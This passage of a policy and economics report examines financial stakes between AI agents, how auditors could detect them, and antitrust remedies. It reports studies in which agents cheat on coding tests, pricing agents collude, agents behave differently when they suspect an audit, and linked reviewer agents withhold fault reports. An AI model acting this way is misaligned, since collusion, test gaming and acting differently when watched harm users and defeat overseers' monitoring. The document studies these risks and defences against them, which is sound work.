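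A similar search might find stakes. If agent B soon sends agent A a tenth of everything it receives, A may have a share in B's revenue, but the payments could also be a fee for a service. Wallets first funded from the same exchange may belong to strangers, and a careful operator can fund each wallet from a different source. Income that arrives by card doesn't appear in wallet records. Xiong and colleagues had trouble even matching payments to particular agents, because several agents can share a wallet.

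A revenue-sharing contract is better evidence if the parties disclose it, voluntarily or because the law requires it. The contract specifies the rate, whether it applies to revenue or profit, how long the arrangement lasts and whether the holder can sell the share. There is no such document for an informal promise to share future profits, a reward share that a developer built into training, or a stake that an operator holds itself and protects by keeping the agents that compete least. To find these, the auditor would need the training records, the agents' instructions and the scores the operator uses to choose among agents.

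Copying an agent can also make a register of stakes useless. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, note that a developer could escape a penalty on one model by re-releasing it with slightly altered parameters. Similarly, if agent A has declared a stake in agent B, and B's operator moves its customers to a copy called C, the register shows a stake in B, which is now idle, and none in C, which earns the money. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), no current standard guarantees that agents which look independent belong to more than one operator.

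### A concentration index that counts stakes

Once an auditor has a list of stakes, the ownership-adjusted index from the airline study can help decide which markets to examine first. Ederer and Tecu, who credit it to O'Brien and Salop, write it as the usual Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) plus a term for ownership:

MHHI = HHI + Σ κᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the market shares of two different sellers, in percent, and κᵢⱼ is seller i's profit weight on seller j. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each direction, because the two weights can differ.

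Two equal sellers have an HHI of 50² + 50² = 5,000. If each puts a weight of 1/3 on the other's profit, each direction adds 1/3 × 50 × 50, or about 833 points, and the index rises to about 6,667, two-thirds of a monopoly's 10,000. In their 2023 guidelines, US authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the index above 1,800. They wrote this standard for full mergers. Applied to these two sellers, it would raise concern at a mutual weight of just over 0.02.

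A high score doesn't prove that anyone competes less. The weights come from ownership, so two agents that ignore their stakes get the same score as two that act on them. The index also has a clear economic meaning only in a model where firms compete by choosing quantities. If the two sellers offered identical products at equal cost and competed once on price, they would still sell at cost, despite their score of 6,667.

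The score also depends on which sellers the auditor counts as part of the market. If the auditor adds a third seller of the same size with no ties to the others, the score falls to 4,074, although the first two are as closely linked as before. Markets for AI agents are hard to define because a general-purpose agent may compete with specialists in dozens of fields. Market shares also respond to prices, which is the central problem in the dispute over the airline regressions. A low score does not rule out close ties, because the index leaves out any stake that the auditor failed to find.

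### Inferring the effect from prices and quantities

To show that a stake matters, economists would normally look at what the sellers do. They can't observe how much weight a firm puts on its rival's profit, so they work backwards from prices and quantities. In the quantity game with two sellers, each sells

q = (a − c) / (3 + κ)

where a is the price at which nobody would buy and c is the cost of a unit. Suppose that an auditor sees each seller sell 30 units. If a − c is 100, the weight must be 1/3. If each unit costs 10 to supply, so that a − c is 90, the weight is zero. The price is 40 in both cases, so it doesn't help. An error of 10 in the cost estimate is enough to make ordinary competition look like the effect of mutual reward shares of 25%. Such an error would be easy to make with AI agents, whose costs depend on how much computing each task takes and on what discount the operator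 gets from its supplier.

Only some kinds of change in demand can separate the two explanations. The table compares sellers that put a weight of 1/3 on each other's profit and have no costs with two kinds of seller that ignore each other's profit. One kind pays 10 per unit. For the other, the cost of each additional unit is a third of the quantity it already sells.

| Demand | Weight of 1/3, no costs | Weight of 0, constant cost | Weight of 0, rising cost |
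|---|---|---|---|
| P = 100 − Q | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Twice as many buyers: P = 100 − Q/2 | 60 | 60 | 54.5 |
| Every buyer will pay 30 more: P = 130 − Q | 39 | 40 | 39 |
| Both slope and intercept change: P = 70 − Q/2 | 42 | 40 | 38.2 |

An auditor could never rule out the constant cost if only the number of buyers changed, or the rising cost if only their willingness to pay changed. Matsumura and Otani (2024), in *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, prove more generally that, apart from a special case, data on price and quantity can separate cost from conduct only if demand changes in both slope and intercept. Their proof takes demand as known and leaves out random disturbances, so real data would be harder to interpret.

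Another solution is to assume that one of the sellers competes normally. In the model of *Empirical Framework for Cournot Oligopoly with Private Information* (2021), an economist can recover only the sum of cost and conduct for each firm. With this assumption, the economist can infer the cost from the one firm's behaviour, and then work out the other firms' conduct. An agent with no stake isn't always suitable as that firm, because such agents don't always compete normally. The GPT-5.2 agents that Fish and colleagues tested had no stakes, yet the usual method would have found a weight of about 0.7.

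Economists can also compare complete theories of how firms behave, as the cereal study did. This method can give the wrong answer if its model of demand or cost is wrong, a risk that *Testing Firm Conduct* (2023) examines. *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (2025) offers a simpler check, based on how a firm's price responds when a rival's product changes. Colluding firms, unlike competing ones, take account of each other's products just as they do their own. A seller with a 25% stake would fall between those two cases, and the test might not give a clear answer.

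A more direct approach is to compare linked sellers with unlinked ones. Texas and other states did this in their lawsuit against BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street over coal. According to Ederer and Tecu, the states alleged that coal companies the three asset managers held shares in cut production while privately held ones did not. But listed and private coal companies may differ in many other ways, and investors chose which ones to own. With AI agents, a researcher can assign the stakes at random.

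### Planting faults

An experiment on cheating offers a good template for detecting such effects. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put 1,260 agents into 420 teams of three and added a fourth member to each team, whose messages they had scripted. Every agent had a programming task with one test that contradicted the instructions, so honest code could not pass every test. The agents cheated in 66.2% of cases when the scripted member announced that it had cheated, 55.7% when it announced that it had reported the problem, and 62.9% when it stayed silent. Because the researchers chose the peer at random and fixed its words, the differences could not come from agents choosing like-minded peers.

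Researchers could test the effect of stakes by keeping the scripted peer's confession the same and varying only the agent's tie to the peer. Half the agents would learn that they receive 25% of what the peer earns, and that the peer loses its fee if anyone reports it. The other half would read a sentence of similar length about a connection worth nothing, such as using the same data centre. The researchers would count how many agents in each group mentioned the confession in their final report. In a second version, the peer would hide a known fault in its work instead of confessing. If a stake made no difference to the reporting of confessed faults but reduced the reporting of hidden ones, linked agents would probably be looking less hard for faults rather than covering them up.

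Suppose unlinked agents report 80% of faults and linked agents 65%. To detect this difference, the researchers would need about 135 trials per group. That figure assumes the usual standards: a 5% chance of a false alarm if stakes have no effect, and an 80% chance of finding an effect of this size if there is one. The number needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

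where p₁ and p₂ are the two report rates. A fall from 80% to 50% would take only about 36 trials per group, while a fall to 75% would take about 1,090. Language-model agents can complete that many trials cheaply, but the trials have to be independent. If the researchers used each fault five times and the results for the same fault had a correlation of 0.3, they would need 2.2 times as many, or about 300 per group instead of 135.

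The choice of models matters too. In earlier work by Ozer and colleagues, two of the seven models never cheated on such tasks and one always did. A model in this test might likewise report every fault however large its stake, which would show only that the stakes were too small to change its behaviour or that the faults were too obvious.

Some of the trials should contain no fault, because a competitor without a stake has a reason to complain about sound work, and a stake would weaken that reason too. If linked agents reported fewer real faults but also made fewer false accusations, the drop in real faults reported might overstate the loss to users.

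Researchers can test whether the agents are responding to money by varying the size of the stake. In the earlier example with a bounty of 10, staying silent paid more than reporting if the stake was above 8%. An agent that followed its financial interest would report with a stake of 5% and stay silent with one of 12%. If the researchers doubled the bounty, it would report in both cases. An agent that reported less often whenever a tie was mentioned, whatever the amounts, would be showing something more like loyalty.

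*When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) comes close to such a comparison. It simulates a repeated academic conference with 50 language-model agents that submit and review papers. Some belong to alliances of five. In one version, allied reviewers try to get their allies' papers accepted as well as their own, which works much like a stake. A reviewer may mark a rival's paper two levels too low or give an ally's paper the top score, with a 1% chance of an audit and a two-round suspension if caught. But the instructions spell out these dishonest options, so the simulation can't show whether agents would think of them unprompted.

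### Assigning stakes at random in simulated markets

The same method works for prices and quantities. Researchers could run many copies of one simulated market and randomly set the size of the stakes in each. In the two-seller quantity game, mutual reward shares of 10%, 25% and 50% should reduce each seller's output from 33.3 to 32.1, 30 and 25 respectively. If output fell in this pattern from the level the same agents chose without stakes, that would be strong evidence that they act on their stakes. Random assignment also removes a problem in the company studies, where firms may buy into a rival because they already collude with it.

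An agent might fail to respond to a stake because it can't work out the right price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Fish and colleagues tested for this by checking whether each model could price well as a monopolist before letting the models compete. They also varied the currency units in case the model reacted to the size of the numbers. A stake test would need a similar check, for example whether the agent can calculate its total earnings from both firms.

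Researchers can also save a market partway through and continue it in several versions, as *Sticky Collusion* (2026) did in a pilot with GPT-6-Luna. In three of five markets, two pricing agents came to charge near the monopoly price. When the researchers kept both agents, both prices stayed in that range in all 30 periods that followed. When they replaced one with a fresh agent, both prices were in that range in 9 of 30 periods, and when they replaced both, in 1 of 30. The fresh agents started above the monopoly price, so the collusion ended without a return to competition.

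This matters when an auditor tests a stake's effect by removing it. If the agents keep their memories, they may go on charging the same prices, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the stake never had an effect. A safer test uses new agents in each version of the market and sets the stakes before they start.

Real cases can be rerun in much the same way if the operator keeps good records. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to record their activities automatically, which human agents don't do. Idowu and colleagues recommend logging messages, actions and changes to memory, and replaying episodes under altered conditions. If agent A failed to report a fault in B's work, an auditor could restore A to the moment before its decision, delete the stake from its instructions and run it a hundred times. This test would not work if the stake had shaped A's training,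 because its effect would remain in the model.

### What could mislead an auditor

Agents that suspect a test may report as though they had no stake, which could hide a real effect. Suppose linked agents did this in half of the trials. A true fall from 80% to 65% would then look like a fall to 72.5%, and researchers would need about 500 trials per group to detect it. Idowu and colleagues suggest auditing at random as well as in response to warning signs, so that agents can't predict when someone is watching. Planting faults in ordinary work, with the principal's consent, would help for the same reason.

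Telling agents that they are being monitored can increase the behavior it is meant to deter. Ozer and colleagues told half of their teams that a human auditor reviewed the team chat. Discussion of tasks, which the rules prohibited, doubled, although the researchers had expected it to fall.

The effect of a shared model can also be mistaken for the effect of a stake. Two agents from one developer are more likely to have a financial tie, but also to run on the same model and overlook the same faults. Idowu and colleagues describe distinguishing coordination from correlation as the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI agents. An experiment can separate the two effects by comparing pairs with and without a stake, both when they share a model and when they don't. If pairs with the same model report 65% of faults whether or not they have a stake, the model is responsible.

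Even a clear result may not show who is responsible. Linked agents might report less because of how the developer trained them, what the operator wrote in their instructions, or an investment the agent itself made. Experiments that change one of these at a time can narrow down the cause, if the auditor has access to all three and the agents still exist. Arbel and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent consults several others about a slow internet connection, something goes wrong, and some of the agents no longer exist by the time investigators arrive.

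Explaining a single silence is harder still. If the report rate falls from 80% to 65%, and a stake never makes an agent more likely to report, then linked agents leave 35 of every 100 faults unreported, including 20 they would have left unreported without a stake. The stake accounts for the other 15, or 43% of the silences. An auditor could therefore be confident that stakes suppress warnings in general and still think that a particular silent agent would probably have said nothing anyway.

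## What rules could limit the harm?

A regulator that limits stakes directly does not have to prove why a particular agent kept quiet. Competition law partly works this way for companies, because authorities can challenge a share purchase before it does any damage. But legislators wrote these laws for companies and shares, and some ties between agents involve neither.

### The law on stakes in competitors

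Section 7 of the Clayton Act, a US law of 1914, forbids anyone to acquire all or part of a company's stock if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". It exempts investors who buy shares solely for investment and do not use them to reduce competition. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025), treated these as two separate conditions and noted that an investor who meets both can later lose the exemption. In the leading case, the Supreme Court ruled in 1957 against the chemicals company du Pont, which owned 23% of General Motors, even though du Pont had bought the shares about thirty years before the government sued.

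The exception is harder to apply to a competitor's passive stake. If Red never votes its 25% of Blue or speaks to anyone there, it could argue that it is not using its shares. A federal appeals court considered a related question in *United States v. Dairy Farmers of America* (2005). A milk cooperative owned half of each of two dairies that competed to supply schools, and it had given up its votes in one of them. The court held that a stake can lessen competition even if the holder has no control, and let the case go ahead. The cooperative later agreed to sell the non-voting stake.

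The 2023 Merger Guidelines, which describe how the FTC and the Department of Justice (DOJ) assess deals, similarly count a buyer's weaker incentive to compete as a possible harm from a minority stake, in addition to any influence the buyer gains over the other company. Courts do not have to follow the guidelines. The Trump administration kept them in February 2025, according to WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025), and no replacement appears to have followed. But Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) doubts that the agencies' current leaders will rely on all the theories in them.

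Regulators also have to know about a stake before they can challenge it. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must report large share purchases in advance, but a buyer that is solely investing doesn't have to file if it ends up with 10% or less of the voting shares. The FTC has long treated competing with the company as a sign that the buyer is not solely investing, so a rival can't safely rely on this exemption. Section 7 also covers non-voting stakes such as Google's in Anthropic, but because the duty to file concerns voting shares, these stakes generally need no filing, however large, unless the holder converts them into voting shares.

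In February 2025 the FTC introduced a longer filing form, which asked buyers for more detail about minority holders and shared directors. A federal judge in Texas struck it down a year later, partly because the FTC had not shown that the benefits justified the costs. The appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, so companies are using the old form while the FTC appeals (Dvorak Law Group, *HSR Update*). The ruling did not affect the 10% exemption. Koenig reported that the agencies were considering another attempt (*After Overhaul Nixed, FTC, DOJ Mull New Merger Rulemaking*, 2026).

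Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, unless their competing sales are small. It doesn't mention shareholders or advisers. An AI agent that in practice ran two competing shops would sit on neither board, so the wording probably wouldn't cover it.

European Union law has a larger gap. Its merger regulation applies only when a buyer gains control of a company. In 2007 the European Commission blocked the airline Ryanair from taking over its rival Aer Lingus, but could not make Ryanair sell its existing stake of nearly 30%. The British authority, which can review smaller stakes, ordered Ryanair in 2013 to cut its holding to 5%. Germany and Austria can also review minority stakes. The Commission proposed in 2014 to extend its own powers to such stakes, then dropped the idea. It was due to finish reforming its merger policy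 by the end of 2026, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*, but new guidelines alone could not bring non-controlling stakes under the regulation.

The European Commission can act when a stake leads to an agreement between competitors. In June 2025 it fined the food-delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo a total of €329 million. Delivery Hero had bought a minority stake in Glovo in 2018, and over the next four years they divided up national markets, exchanged confidential information and agreed not to hire each other's staff. This was the first time the Commission had punished the anticompetitive use of a minority stake in a rival. The Commission stressed that owning such a stake is not illegal in itself. If Delivery Hero had merely competed less hard because it owned part of Glovo, there would have been no agreement to punish.

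### Texas v. BlackRock

The largest test of Section 7 against common owners is the coal lawsuit. Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024, and two more states joined in January 2025. They alleged that the three firms had agreed to use their shares to press coal companies to produce less, citing the climate. The states brought one claim over the shares under Section 7 and another under the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Texas et al. v. BlackRock, Inc. et al* (2024) reproduces the complaint, which accuses coal producers of obeying BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, and other asset managers instead of the market.

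The three firms together owned between 8% and 34% of each of nine listed coal producers. The firms replied that they were passive investors and that Section 7's exception protected them. In May 2025 the FTC and the DOJ sided with the states in a joint statement to the court. According to the FTC's summary, the agencies argued that the exception is narrow and that asset managers can be liable when they use holdings in several competitors for anticompetitive ends.

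The court let most of the case continue in August 2025. It ruled that an "acquisition" under Section 7 includes continuing to hold shares, so the states could challenge each entire holding, no matter when the firms had bought it. The judge found that the exception did not cover investors who had allegedly voted against directors and pressed managers to reduce output. The judge also cited the states' figures, in which the coal companies' output fell by 18–19% between 2019 and 2022 while prices rose by 21–25%.

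At that stage the court had to assume the states' allegations were true, so it did not decide why output fell. S&P Global (2025) reported that broader economic and logistical problems seemed to have held production back. *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the fall to cheaper renewable energy.

Vanguard settled in February 2026, denying that it broke the law but agreeing to pay $29.5 million and to follow "Passivity Commitments" for five years. Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* summarises them. Vanguard will not urge any company to cut its carbon emissions, and will not threaten to sell shares to make a company act. It will vote and talk to companies only to further the financial interests of the investors in its funds.

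BlackRock and State Street are still contesting the states' lawsuit. In March 2026 they asked the court to decide part of the case in their favour without a trial, and they filed their last written argument on that request in May, according to MLex's *BlackRock, State Street file reply for judgment against US states' antitrust claims* (2026). In November Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, won the election for Texas attorney general, whose office leads the lawsuit, according to Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*. It is unclear whether he will press the case as hard as Ken Paxton, the Republican who brought it, but twelve other states are also suing.

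The case leaves open whether passive holdings in competitors are illegal. SIFMA's *State of Texas, et al. v. BlackRock, et. al* (2025), a brief from a financial-industry group, raised that question, but the court did not have to answer it because the states alleged votes, meetings and an agreement. For now, the ruling means that a large investor can face a lawsuit over minority stakes and risks losing the exception if it uses them to press for lower output. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

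The settlement also requires Vanguard to vote for whatever brings its funds the best long-term returns. A fund that owns shares in every listed coal company might earn more if they all produced less. Vanguard's commitments are meant to keep it passive, but they rule out a climate motive much more clearly than a financial one, so they would still allow it to prefer softer competition between these companies.

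### Who answers for an agent's holdings?

Section 7 of the Clayton Act restricts when a "person" may acquire stock, and the Act counts companies and associations as persons, but not AI agents. If a company buys shares that its agent chose, the law applies to the company as usual. It is harder to apply to ties that involve no shares. The table shows how US law would probably treat the forms described earlier. No court has ruled on any of them for AI agents, so the entries are inferences from existing law.

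| Tie | Law most likely to apply | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A company run by one agent owns shares in a rival agent's company | Section 7 | The company that owns the shares |
| One agent's operator receives part of a rival's revenue under a contract | Sherman Act, if the contract restrains trade | The parties to the contract |
| A developer builds a reward share into training | No clear rule unless the competitors agreed to it | The developer |
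| An operator keeps the agents that compete least with a firm it partly owns | Section 7, through the operator's shares | The operator |
| Two agents work for one owner | Usually none, because a company cannot conspire with itself | The owner |

The FTC also has a general power to act against unfair methods of competition, even where there is no agreement. It could try to use this power against a reward share, but that use is untested.

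Responsibility could fall on the owner who receives the money, the operator who runs the agent, or the developer who trained it. Each can claim that someone else made the decision. An operator that rents a model might not know about a reward share in its training, and the developer might not know that the operator's instructions mention a stake. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously, but a court must still decide how to divide the blame.

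A sensible first rule would make operators responsible for whatever their agents hold, and developers responsible for ties that come from training. Hadfield and Koh worry that the law seldom holds people liable for what they could not foresee, but that is less of a problem here. Nobody can predict everything an agent will do when told to make money, but an operator can check each night whether the agent's wallet contains a rival's tokens. A duty to sell those tokens would require much less foresight than a duty to prevent soft pricing.

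An operator could avoid fines by running the agent through a company with no assets and abandoning the company when regulators fine it. Regulators could require a deposit or insurance, but small operators would then pay for a risk that comes mostly from larger ones.

### Limits on the size of a stake

The best-known proposal for a cap concerns common ownership. *A Proposal to Limit the Anti-Competitive Power of Institutional Investors* (Posner, Scott Morton and Weyl, 2017) would let investors in a concentrated industry own either as much as they liked of one firm or shares in several firms totaling no more than 1% of the industry. Index funds that gave up all influence over companies would be exempt. A competitor already has an interest in itself, so the one-firm rule would forbid it any stake in a rival.

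A milder cap would still help. In the two-seller quantity game, mutual stakes of 10% held through companies raise the price from 33.3 to 35.5, compared with 38.5 for stakes of 25%. Stakes of 1% raise it to only 33.6. But a cap on each stake does not limit their combined effect. If n firms each own a fraction α of every other firm and payouts circulate, each firm's weight on each rival is

α / (1 − (n − 2)α)

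If each firm may own up to 10% of each rival, the weight it puts on a rival's profit relative to its own can reach 0.2 with seven firms. With ten firms it can reach 0.5, because rivals can then own 90% of each firm. Regulators would do better to cap the total share of a firm that its competitors may own, or the profit weight itself.

Agents make a cap easier to evade. An operator could split its stake among five agents holding 9% each, and each would comply. To prevent this, regulators would have to add up all holdings with the same ultimate owner, but no public record yet reliably links agents to their owners. Regulators would also have to decide which agents compete with each other, which is no easier for a cap than for a concentration index.

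### Passivity and disclosure

A passivity rule lets the investor keep its stake but forbids it to vote, press the managers or receive confidential information. The rule suits common ownership better than cross-ownership, though Antón and colleagues' work on executive pay suggests that even outside owners can soften competition by not pushing firms to compete harder. A passivity rule would have prohibited Delivery Hero's contacts with Glovo but not Red's softer pricing.

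AI agents allow a stricter version. An operator could keep every mention of the stake out of the pricing agent's training, instructions and files, with more certainty than a company could have about what its sales director knows. It could also judge the agent only on the agent's own profit. These steps would block the routes described earlier by which a stake can affect a decision, as long as the operator also ignored the stake when choosing which agents to copy. Ignoring it would mean giving up money, so an operator that owns a quarter of a competitor has a reason to cheat. An outsider could verify that the operator had ignored the stake only by seeing the scores it used to choose the agents.

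Disclosure takes little effort and lets users look for an independent second opinion, but experiments with people suggest it should not be the only safeguard. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), had advisers help other people guess the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were too high exaggerated more if they had to disclose that incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with AI advisers that own stakes.

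A public register carries a further risk with agents, because an agent might read it and act on an owner's stake that it otherwise wouldn't know about. An operator could avoid this by giving the disclosure to the user and the regulator while keeping it out of the agent's context, but an agent that browses the web would be hard to shield.

### Reviewers without a stake

Under US securities rules, an accountant is not independent if they have any direct financial interest in the company they audit, or an indirect one large enough to matter. The rule also covers the close family of people who work on the audit. It applies whether or not a particular auditor would give in to temptation, which is an advantage when the reviewer is an AI agent whose goals nobody can inspect.

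Banning AI reviewers from holding stakes in the agents they review would have fewer drawbacks than a general cap on stakes. A reviewer does not need a stake to do its job, and it could still hold stakes in agents it doesn't review. The main drawback would be losing the closer monitoring that a part-owner might do, but an operator could replace this by paying for each fault found.

It is hard to decide how far up the chain of ownership the rule should reach. If it covered the developers behind the agents, Google's Gemini could not review work by Anthropic's Claude, because Google owns part of Anthropic. Amazon's models could not either, and Amazon and Microsoft each own parts of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Users would have few capable reviewers from unconnected companies to choose from. A second copy of Claude would be the cheapest alternative and holds no shares in anyone, but it may overlook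 the same faults as the first. One possible compromise, taken from the rule for auditors, is to ban all direct stakes but only those indirect stakes above a certain size.

A ban on stakes also leaves auditors with another conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone else recheck part of their work. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Random assignment would also suit AI agents, because it would make it harder for two reviewers to approve each other's work in turn. That arrangement resembles a mutual stake,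 but no ownership rule would forbid it.

### Larger rewards for reporting

Where a ban is impractical, a principal can pay more for reports. By the rule derived earlier, if reporting costs an agent 2, an agent with a 25% stake in a rival will report a fault that costs the rival 100 only if the bounty exceeds 27. If the rival has to pay the bounty as a fine, the bounty must exceed 36, because the agent bears a quarter of the fine through its stake. Bounties could therefore be smaller if they came from a fund that all users pay into rather than from the rival at fault.

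The bounty also works only if the agent's objective gives it weight. Since July 2025, the DOJ has offered people who report certain antitrust crimes between 15% and 30% of the resulting criminal fine, but an AI agent can't claim such a reward. Its operator would have to build an equivalent into the agent's goals, and an operator with a stake in the rival might prefer not to. Large bounties also attract false accusations, so somebody has to check the reports.

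Heim and colleagues found that firms acquired stakes in their competitors after governments introduced leniency programmes for cartel members who confess. If operators of AI agents responded to a bounty the same way, a larger bounty would lead to larger stakes, and the bounty would have to keep growing. A bounty would work better alongside a cap on those stakes.

### Written rules and enforced rules

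All these remedies assume that agents or their operators follow the rules. *Institutional AI* tested what happens when nobody enforces them. It used the market from Lin and colleagues' experiment, in which two firms choose how much of two products to sell. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairings used the same model for both firms, and three used different models. The researchers ran 90 markets under each of three arrangements. The first had no rules. The second added a written ban on collusion and on dividing the market to each agent's instructions. In the third, a program watched the public sales figures and punished firms that seemed to be dividing the market.

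The first punishment was a warning. Fines then rose from 35% of a firm's profit for the round to 75% and then 100%, and a firm that persisted could lose the right to sell for several rounds. Firms that returned to normal competition could earn credits towards smaller fines. The program never changed an agent's decisions, but it showed both agents their current standing in every round.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
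|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

A run usually counted as severe if a firm specialised more than two and a half times as much as under ordinary competition, or if a product's sales were at least 80% more concentrated. Enforcement lowered the average score in all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect, and the score for two GPT-5 Mini agents rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

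This is good evidence that agents respond to penalties they can anticipate, but weaker evidence that customers gained. The program punished concentration and specialisation, and the researchers judged its success by the same two measures, so agents that learned to avoid the pattern would score well even if they found another way to hold back from competing. The program also intervened often, in 81 of the 90 runs, and issued 427 fines and 303 warnings. Total profit fell by about 16%, but the fines account for part of that fall.

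None of the agents in Lin and colleagues' experiment had a stake in its rival, and these rules might detect only some of the effects of a stake. With the experiment's costs, mutual reward shares of 25% would lead each firm to sell slightly more of the product it makes cheaply (48 units instead of 46.7) and about a third less of the other (18 instead of 26.7). Each firm would be about two-thirds more specialised than under ordinary competition, which scores 2 (moderate) on the study's scale. But concentration would stay below the program's limit for easing a punishment. If the two firms had the same costs, each would sell less of both products, and neither specialisation nor concentration would rise.

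According to the study, deterring collusion itself requires that the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty at least equal the extra profit from colluding. A stake changes this condition only if the penalties are uneven. If the program fines both firms equally, an agent with a weight of 1/3 on its rival's profit counts a third more gain and a third more loss, so the condition stays the same. If it fines only the agent's own firm, the agent still counts a third of the rival's gain, so the penalty has to be a third larger.

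### What broad limits would cost

Investors object that strict limits would make it harder to diversify. How much harder depends on how many industries they can choose from. Suppose that each company's shares carry an independent risk of 30% a year. An investor with equal holdings in four companies in each of 100 industries would bear a company-specific risk of 1.5% a year. With one company in each industry, that risk would be 3%. The increase is real but small compared with the swings of the whole market. The limits would hurt index funds more, because they could no longer hold the full index cheaply.

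This objection has less force for AI agents. An agent has no pension to protect, and its principal can spread the risk by investing elsewhere. A ban on agents holding shares in direct rivals would therefore reduce diversification only slightly, though the principal might then buy the same shares and recreate the ownership tie at the principal's level.

Access to capital is a more serious concern. BlackRock argued, in a statement quoted by ESG Dive, that forcing asset managers to sell their coal shares would make it harder for coal companies to raise money. S&P Global reported that several prominent conservatives feared the Texas lawsuit would hurt the industry it was meant to help. In AI, a strict ban on cross-ownership might have kept Amazon and Google from softening their rivalry with Anthropic, but it might also have left Anthropic without enough money to compete with them effectively.

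Broad limits would also block beneficial stakes. Cooperation requires reward shares of more than a third in Kölle's prisoner's dilemma, and profit weights of at least 0.33 among the learning agents that stripped the apple patches. A 10% cap would rule out both. It would also limit how much stakes could slow a race between AI developers, where their possible benefit is largest.

Regulators could allow exceptions, as they do for companies. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, US firms can notify the authorities of a joint research project. If someone later sues, the court must weigh the project's benefits against its harm, and if the firms lose, they pay only the actual damages rather than triple that amount. Operators could similarly register one agent's stake in another, stating its purpose, size and end date. A shared interest in a single cost, such as the cost of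 delays at the warehouses' loading bay, would be easier to approve than a share of all profits.

Such a system would need clear guidance, and there is little now. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), the request covers algorithmic pricing and the sharing of information and data. Until the agencies issue new guidelines, an operator that wants its agent to share costs with a competitor's agent has to guess which kinds of cooperation they will accept.
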